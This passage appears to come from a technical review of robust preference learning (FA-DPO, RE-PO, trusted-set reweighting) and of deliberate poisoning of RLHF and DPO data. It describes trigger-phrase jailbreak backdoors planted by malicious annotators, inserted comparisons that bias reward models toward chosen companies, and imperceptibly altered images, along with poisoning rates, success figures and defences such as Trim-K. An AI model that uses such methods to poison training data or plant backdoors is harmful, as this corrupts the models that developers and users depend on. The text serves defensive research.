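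In the experiments, a randomly initialised flip model assigned each pair a flip probability, and the researchers reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. They also removed UltraFeedback pairs with small score differences before adding the flips. With 40% of the labels flipped, Pythia-1B trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 54.1% for the next-best method. Llama-3.1-8B ranked 78.9% correctly with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO.

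The gains are large, but the test suits the method. A fixed rule based on features determined which labels to flip, and FA-DPO learns a rule of the same type. FA-DPO received only the length features, which made the task harder because the simulated flips could depend on others too. Even so, human errors may not follow such a sharp rule.

The theory also assumes much of what the method needs to learn. One theorem shows that training recovers the clean preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and another shows that the flip model converges to the right parameters if the preference model is already accurate. Neither guarantees that learning both models at once will recover the clean preferences and the right flip probabilities. In the worked example, a model with no length bias and 40% flips in one half fits the labels exactly as well as a model with a length bias and no flips.

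FA-DPO's features could not represent the example's errors anyway, because they measure how much the answers differ in length but not whether the labelled winner is the longer one. The lengths differ by one unit in both halves, so the length features would give both halves the same flip probability. An analyst could add a feature for the direction of this difference, but would then have to decide how much of the observed preference for length is error.

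### Inferring each annotator's reliability

RE-PO, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, uses the identity of the annotator. It assumes that annotator k gives the correct label with a constant probability η_k. If the model gives the observed label a probability of p, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη_k / [pη_k + (1 − p)(1 − η_k)].

The model is trained on each observed label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w. The method then updates η_k towards the average w of annotator k's labels, and repeats. This is an expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model.

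For example, suppose the model assigns a label a probability of 0.12. If the label comes from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.55, so the observed label gets slightly more weight than the opposite one. If the annotator's reliability is 0.6, w is 0.17 and the opposite label gets most of the weight. The gamma loss would treat the label identically in both cases.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, which has training data from 227 identified annotators. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers and the win rate is corrected for the judge's preference for long ones. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral-7B.

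RE-PO was also compared with Hölder-DPO on data based on UltraFeedback, with no labels deliberately flipped. These data don't identify the annotators, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one person.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Hölder-DPO beat ordinary DPO with one model and lost to it with the other, so its advantage on artificially flipped labels may not extend to ordinary data. RE-PO did better with both models. It had no information about individual annotators here, so its advantage must come from other features of the method.

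The reliability estimates depend on a well-calibrated preference model. They provably converge to the true values if the model's probabilities are exactly right. In tests with artificial noise, the estimates stayed close to the true reliabilities even though the model was only approximately calibrated. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable.

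RE-PO gives each annotator a single reliability, which cannot describe a length bias. An annotator who never errs when the better answer is longer, but errs 40% of the time when it is shorter, has an average reliability of 80% if the two kinds of pair are equally common. RE-PO would apply that figure to both. If everyone follows the same faulty guideline, comparing annotators cannot expose the error, because no one's labels stand out. The method can also assign low reliability to annotators who hold a minority view. On MultiPref, it estimated high reliability for most annotators and low reliability for a smaller group, but the estimates do not show whether that group was careless or had different preferences.

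### Weighting comparisons against a trusted set

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use a small set of trusted comparisons to reweight the training data. They give every training comparison a weight, train a reward model with log loss, and measure its loss on the trusted set. They then differentiate through the training steps to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed that loss. They lower the weights of comparisons that increase the loss on the trusted set, raise the weights of those that reduce it, and repeat the process over several training runs.

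A trusted set would supply the information missing from the worked example by showing that the better answer wins 88% of the time whether it is longer or shorter. In the half with flipped labels, reducing the weight of every label for the longer answer to 0.18 would make the true values a = 2 and b = 0 the best fit. Driss and colleagues make the same distinction between robust statistics, which looks for inconsistencies within the data, and their method, which relies on an additional sample to define what the model should learn.

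They also prove a result for linear regression with a similar kind of error. The training labels are correct in one half of the input space and wrong by a small amount in the other. If the method could search perfectly for the subset of the training data that is best for the trusted set, its error would fall to zero as the training data grew. Training on all the data and then fine-tuning on the same trusted examples would leave some error however much the training data grew. The practical method only approximates the perfect search.

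In the main experiments, they trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. The trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or checked for correctness. Weighting reduced the log loss on a separate test set from 0.6631 to 0.5572. A model that gave both answers a 50% chance every time would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about these comparisons.

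That improvement does not measure how many labelling errors the method corrected. Arena covers many subjects, so some of the gain probably came from giving more weight to technical questions. An experiment with AI-generated labels is closer to the problem of biased annotators. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, relabelled the Arena pairs and agreed with the human labels 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 of these labels to 45,000 human ones gave no improvement over the human labels alone without weighting, but with weighting the combination did better than either source.

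The trusted set can be small. When the team divided a fixed supply of technical comparisons, the best results came from using 250 to set the weights and the rest for ordinary training. Differentiating through training takes a lot of compute, but weights learned with the small model also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The method depends on the trusted set being labeled correctly. If the annotators of that set share the length bias, the method will give more weight to comparisons that reinforce it. Data selection can also introduce such a bias. When Driss and colleagues tested older techniques that keep only the examples that look most useful, strict selection left a set in which the preferred answers tended to be longer. They suggest that the reward model then learned to use length as a shortcut, which would explain why its test loss rose sharply.

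## Deliberate poisoning of comparisons

An attacker can choose which comparisons to corrupt, and will prefer those that the developer's checks or training loss are likely to miss. By contrast, an annotator who favours long answers makes the same mistakes whether or not anybody checks the labels.

### Flipping labels and inserting comparisons

An attacker who flips labels reverses some of the preferences in an existing dataset without changing the number of comparisons or the text of the answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) treats this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker tries to bring the trained language model close to a chosen target with as few flips as possible, sometimes under a fixed budget of K flips.

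An attacker who inserts comparisons also chooses the prompts and may write the answers. Public datasets make this easier, because developers often train on comparisons they did not collect. Some annotators have similar control. In HH-RLHF, the same person chose the prompt and ranked the two answers.

Whether an attacker flips labels or inserts comparisons matters for a robust loss because a flipped label usually conflicts with honest labels on similar pairs, whereas inserted comparisons can cover prompts for which the dataset has almost no honest labels.

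### What attacks have achieved

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator who adds a secret phrase, called a trigger, to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They poisoned part of HH-RLHF this way and trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on unpoisoned data scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. With 212 poisoned conversations (0.5% of the data), accuracy on test prompts containing the trigger fell to about 40%. With 5% poisoned, it fell to about 30%.

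Accuracy on prompts without the trigger held up even when 10% of the training data were poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack. Poisoning the conversations with the largest difference in harmfulness worked about as well as poisoning random ones. An attacker may therefore lose little by avoiding the clear-cut pairs that a robust loss discounts most.

Transferring the backdoor to the language model was harder. The attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive reinforcement learning, where the language model writes its own answers and the attacker can no longer label them.

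In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used no trigger. They inserted comparisons that favoured answers mentioning a particular company or group in a chosen tone. One of their datasets was Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which infers preferences from votes on Reddit. The table gives averages over six companies or groups and two tones.

| Dataset | Comparisons inserted | Accuracy on clean pairs, before and after | Inserted answer beats the original preferred answer, before and after |
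|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | 4.6% | 71.8%, 71.8% | 22.2%, 87.8% |
| SHP | 1% | 72.6%, 72.7% | 64.7%, 89.8% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained language models for three rounds on the answers that the poisoned reward models ranked highest. By their criteria, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. A reward model trained on clean data rarely picked the attacker's answers unless most of the candidates already mentioned the target, so they recommend getting reward model data from a trusted or separate source.

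*GREAT* (2025) summarizes earlier attacks as needing to poison 1% to 5% of the data, and studies backdoors that also respond to triggers absent from the training set. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows that a model can learn poisoned preferences without reliably acting on them. The researchers trained two language models with DPO on HH-RLHF data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Both models learned to give the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but the attack succeeded in only 30% of tests with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. A separate reward model outputs only a score, so learning the poisoned preferences is enough to corrupt it.

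### Why a trigger defeats down-weighting

Few unpoisoned comparisons contain a rare trigger, so a reward model can learn to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present and still fit the rest of the data. Once it has learned this, it no longer assigns the poisoned labels a low probability.

Suppose the trigger appears in 200 poisoned comparisons, all labelled in favour of the harmful answer, and in 10 honest ones, all labelled in favour of the safe answer. A model that recognises the trigger can give these 210 pairs their own margin, and the gamma loss then fits the observed label frequencies whatever the value of γ. The fitted margin in favour of the harmful answer is log(200/10) = 3.0. This gives the poisoned labels a probability of 0.95 and the honest ones 0.05, so a detector that removed the least probable labels would delete the honest ones.

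The tail condition holds for a model that matches people's real preferences, since it would give the harmful labels a low probability, but it fails for the model that training produces. The gamma loss can still delay the shift from the first model to the second. In a simple calculation, suppose training changes only the effect of the trigger and uses the same small step size under both losses. If the safe answer's reward starts 4 higher, the gamma loss with γ = 1 needs about eight times as many steps as log loss to make the harmful answer's reward 1 higher. If the two rewards start equal, it needs only 1.8 times as many. Early stopping might exploit the longer delay, but a reward model trained on the poisoned data from the beginning gets only the shorter delay.

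As Rando and Tramèr added more poisoned data, their reward models became more confident in the harmful answers on prompts containing the trigger. The reversal was strongest on pairs where the models had clearly favoured the safe answer without the trigger.

Adding honestly labeled comparisons with the same trigger would help. If there were 1,000 of them, the attacker's 200 labels would make up only 17% of the comparisons with that trigger. But a developer who does not know the trigger cannot collect these comparisons deliberately.

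### Poisoned images with honest labels

Some attacks do not need wrong labels. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked reward models for image generators with a method called BadReward. The attacker submits pairs of images for honest annotators to label. One image in each pair looks normal and better than the other, but the attacker has altered it slightly so that the reward model's image encoder represents it as if it contained a concept the attacker chose. In a blind test with 120 such pairs, the majority of annotators chose the altered image in 91.67% of pairs and flagged 0.83% of the altered images as suspicious.

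The team poisoned 2% of the training data and tested six combinations of trigger and concept on two types of reward model. Before the attack, the reward models scored images with the chosen concept higher in 8% to 56% of test pairs. After the attack, they did so in 88% to 100%.

In this attack, the tail condition fails even for a correct model. The annotators did prefer the better-looking image, so a correct model of their preferences should not assign the label a low probability. Duan and colleagues tested this with two detectors based on a reward model trained only on clean data. The table shows each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

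| What the detector treats as suspicious | AUROC | Poison caught when 5% of clean pairs are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A low score for the preferred image | 0.657 | 8.6% |
| A small or negative margin | 0.670 | 4.5% |

The poisoned pairs had somewhat lower margins than clean pairs on average, but few had extremely low ones. At the 5% threshold, the margin detector caught slightly fewer poisoned pairs than random flagging would have. The best of four other detectors, which looked for unusual image features, caught 23.8%.

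These results concern detection, and the team did not train a reward model with a gamma loss. They are still discouraging, because the gamma loss also weights each label by its margin. Duan and colleagues expect robust training methods to weaken the attack without removing it, since the reward model would still learn to rank the attacker's concept higher, but they did not test this experimentally.

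### What the gamma loss offers against flips

The prospects are better against flipped labels, because honest labels on similar pairs can contradict them. Consider a linear reward model with margin m = w·v, where v is the difference between the features of the two answers. Under log loss, a correct label contributes −σ(−m)v to the gradient. Flipping it reverses the signs of m and v, so the contribution becomes σ(m)v. The difference is

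σ(m)v + σ(−m)v = v,

because the two probabilities add up to 1. A flip therefore shifts the gradient by the same amount whether the model is certain about the pair or undecided. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, base a defence on this fact.

The same step also works for the gamma loss, although this calculation does not come from their work. The gamma loss multiplies the gradient of either label by the same factor k_γ(m), so a flip shifts the gradient by k_γ(m)v. With γ = 1, the factor is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.61 at 0.5 and 0.71 at 0. If the feature differences are equally large, an attacker needs about 14 flips at a margin of 3 to shift the gradient as much as one flip at a margin of 0.

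This pushes the attacker towards near-ties without stopping the attack. Two very different answers can have nearly equal scores, for example when one's greater accuracy offsets the other's greater politeness. A flip on such a pair keeps most of its effect, and v is large. Enough of these flips in the same direction would change how the reward model trades accuracy against politeness. The clean pairs with wide margins could have counteracted that change, but the gamma loss reduces their influence too.

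At the start of training, when every pair is close to a tie, the gamma loss does not downweight poisoned pairs relative to clean ones. Since the loss can have several minima, the poisoned pairs' early influence could also affect where training ends.

### Trimming pairs by their possible impact

Yang and colleagues rank pairs by how much flipping the label could shift the gradient. A pair's impact score is β times the length of v, where β is the scale of the implicit reward in DPO. Reversing a label changes the direction of v but not its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot change the score. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores before training. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the lowest weights to those with the highest scores.

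Both methods need a number K that is at least as large as the number of flips. Write s₁, s₂, … for the impact scores from largest to smallest, and N for the number of comparisons. For Trim-K, the gradient on the attacked data then differs from the gradient on the full clean dataset by at most

B + K · s_(K+1) / (N − K),

where B is the change caused by removing clean information. The other term limits the effect of the flips that remain. It depends on s_(K+1) because Trim-K has already removed every pair with a higher score.

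For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have an impact score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.5, and the attacker can flip 100 labels. Without a defence, the flips can shift the average gradient by up to 200/1,000 = 0.2. After trimming, the limit is 50/900 = 0.056. But removing the 100 pairs also changes the gradient, and the general formula in the paper only guarantees that B is at most

(K · s_(K+1) + s₁ + … + s_K) / N = 0.25.

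With this formula for B, the total limit for Trim-K is always larger than the limit without any defence, because the limit without defence is (s₁ + … + s_K)/N. Trimming therefore gives a better guarantee only when the actual B is much smaller, which happens if the remaining pairs train the model in roughly the same way as the removed ones. Yang and colleagues do not claim that their bounds show trimming is better against every attack.

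They tested the defence on 160,000 SHP comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped. A fixed text encoder turned each prompt and answer into 384 numbers, and training adjusted only the weights on those numbers. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model trained on clean data, measured over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where lower is better. The penalty discourages the parameters from moving far from their starting point.

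| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips towards a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Debiased loss | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K's best result, the drop from 0.155 to 0.018, comes from an attack that flips exactly the pairs Trim-K removes. The targeted attack also flips pairs with lower impact, and only 42% of its flips were among the pairs Trim-K removed. Trimming alone did worse than ordinary DPO against this attack. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, and adding Trim-K to it reduced the distance by a further 9.3%, from 0.1296 to 0.1176. WDPO, an older method designed for shifts in the data distribution, achieved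 a lower distance of 0.103.

Dr. DPO's result is the most relevant to the gamma loss, since both favour probable labels. Under both deliberate attacks, Dr. DPO was much further from the clean model than ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues explain that once the model has fitted the attacked labels, giving more weight to probable labels can favour the poisoned labels over the honest ones that contradict them. They used β′ = 1, at which Dr. DPO has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss on the full dataset, so the result suggests that the sigmoid loss's tolerance of random flips does not extend to flips chosen by an attacker. The debiased loss was given the true flip rate and did best against random flips, but it also failed against both attacks. The gamma loss could still behave differently because of its normalising term.

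Choosing K is difficult in practice, because the guarantee no longer applies if K is too small and the developer loses clean data if it is too large. With K set to 48,000 on a dataset with no flips, Trim-K moved the model 0.018 away from the clean result and Soft-Trim-K moved it 0.007. In smaller tests on three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped towards a target, but did worse when only 5% were.

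The theory also requires fixed features. When training changes the whole network, v and the ranking of pairs change too. Yang and colleagues tried a neural network with eight hidden units on top of fixed features. Under a targeted attack on 30% of the labels, the distance was 0.141 with the penalty alone, 0.115 with the penalty and Trim-K, and 0.106 when they also recalculated the impact scores during training.

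Trimming and the gamma loss miss different attacks. An attacker can evade the gamma loss by making bad labels probable, but this does not help against Trim-K, which ignores the label. However, Trim-K also removes informative honest pairs and leaves flips on low-impact pairs. A near-tie between two very different answers is a good target under the gamma loss, but Trim-K would remove it because it has a high impact score.

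### Guarantees depend on who chooses the bad labels

Trim-K's guarantee covers any choice of up to K flips. Other guarantees look stronger because they assume an attacker with less freedom. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues replace log loss with the Brier score (the density power loss with α = 1) and combine it with a DPO variant that penalises large departures from the reference model more heavily. They bound how far the trained model's average true reward can fall below that of a comparison model.

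| Assumption | What the attacker can choose | Limit on the remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at a known rate | Nothing | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n comparisons |
| Huber contamination of labels | The replacement for each label that chance selects | Has an added term proportional to √α, where α is the chance of selection |
| Worst-case budget (Trim-K) | Which K labels to flip | Includes a term for surviving flips and the cost of removing clean data |

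For random flips, Zhou and colleagues rescale the labels using the known flip rate, and the error disappears with enough data. Their results hold for general models, including neural networks, if the candidate models include the ideal one and the implicit rewards stay within fixed limits.

Under Huber contamination, more data cannot remove the √α term, and reducing α from 4% to 1% only halves it. The limit also contains a factor of at least e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. If R is 2, this factor is about 55. With α = 1% and the unspecified constants set to 1, the limit is then about 5.5, but rewards between 0 and 2 can differ by at most 2. The guarantee is informative only if rewards vary little or contamination is very rare.

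It also does not cover triggers. This version of Huber contamination selects each label with the same independent probability α, whatever its prompt contains. If α is 0.002, about one label in 500 is bad, both among prompts with the trigger and among the rest. A real attacker can corrupt the same overall share of the data but put all the bad labels on trigger prompts. In the example with 200 poisoned and 10 honest comparisons, α would have to be about 0.95 to describe the trigger group, but the theorem allows at most 0.5.

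Neither Trim-K's guarantee nor that of Zhou and colleagues covers inserted comparisons. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many comparisons an attacker must insert to make the trained language model match a chosen target. They assume that rewards are linear in fixed features, and that the attacker knows the training setup and can produce a pair with any desired feature difference.

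For a separate reward model that scores single answers, they prove that an attacker never needs more than about

(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.278

inserted comparisons. Here n is the number of clean comparisons, ω is a set of reward weights that leads to the target language model, ‖ω‖ is its length, and λ is the strength of weight decay. The limit grows with the clean dataset. If ‖ω‖ is 1, it allows for about seven inserted comparisons per clean one, far more than the 1% to 5% that worked in experiments. Those attacks had narrower aims than dictating the model's behaviour on every prompt, and the formula only gives a number that is sufficient.

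A developer would rather know the smallest number of poisoned comparisons an attacker would need. Nika and colleagues derive such a minimum for DPO, but their formula subtracts n, the number of clean comparisons. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10 between the target parameters and the reference model's parameters, the minimum is about 360 − n, which is negative and therefore uninformative for datasets with more than about 360 clean comparisons. They also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison than a separate reward model as the target moves further from the reference model, but this conclusion relies on the same minimum, so it is also uninformative for large datasets.
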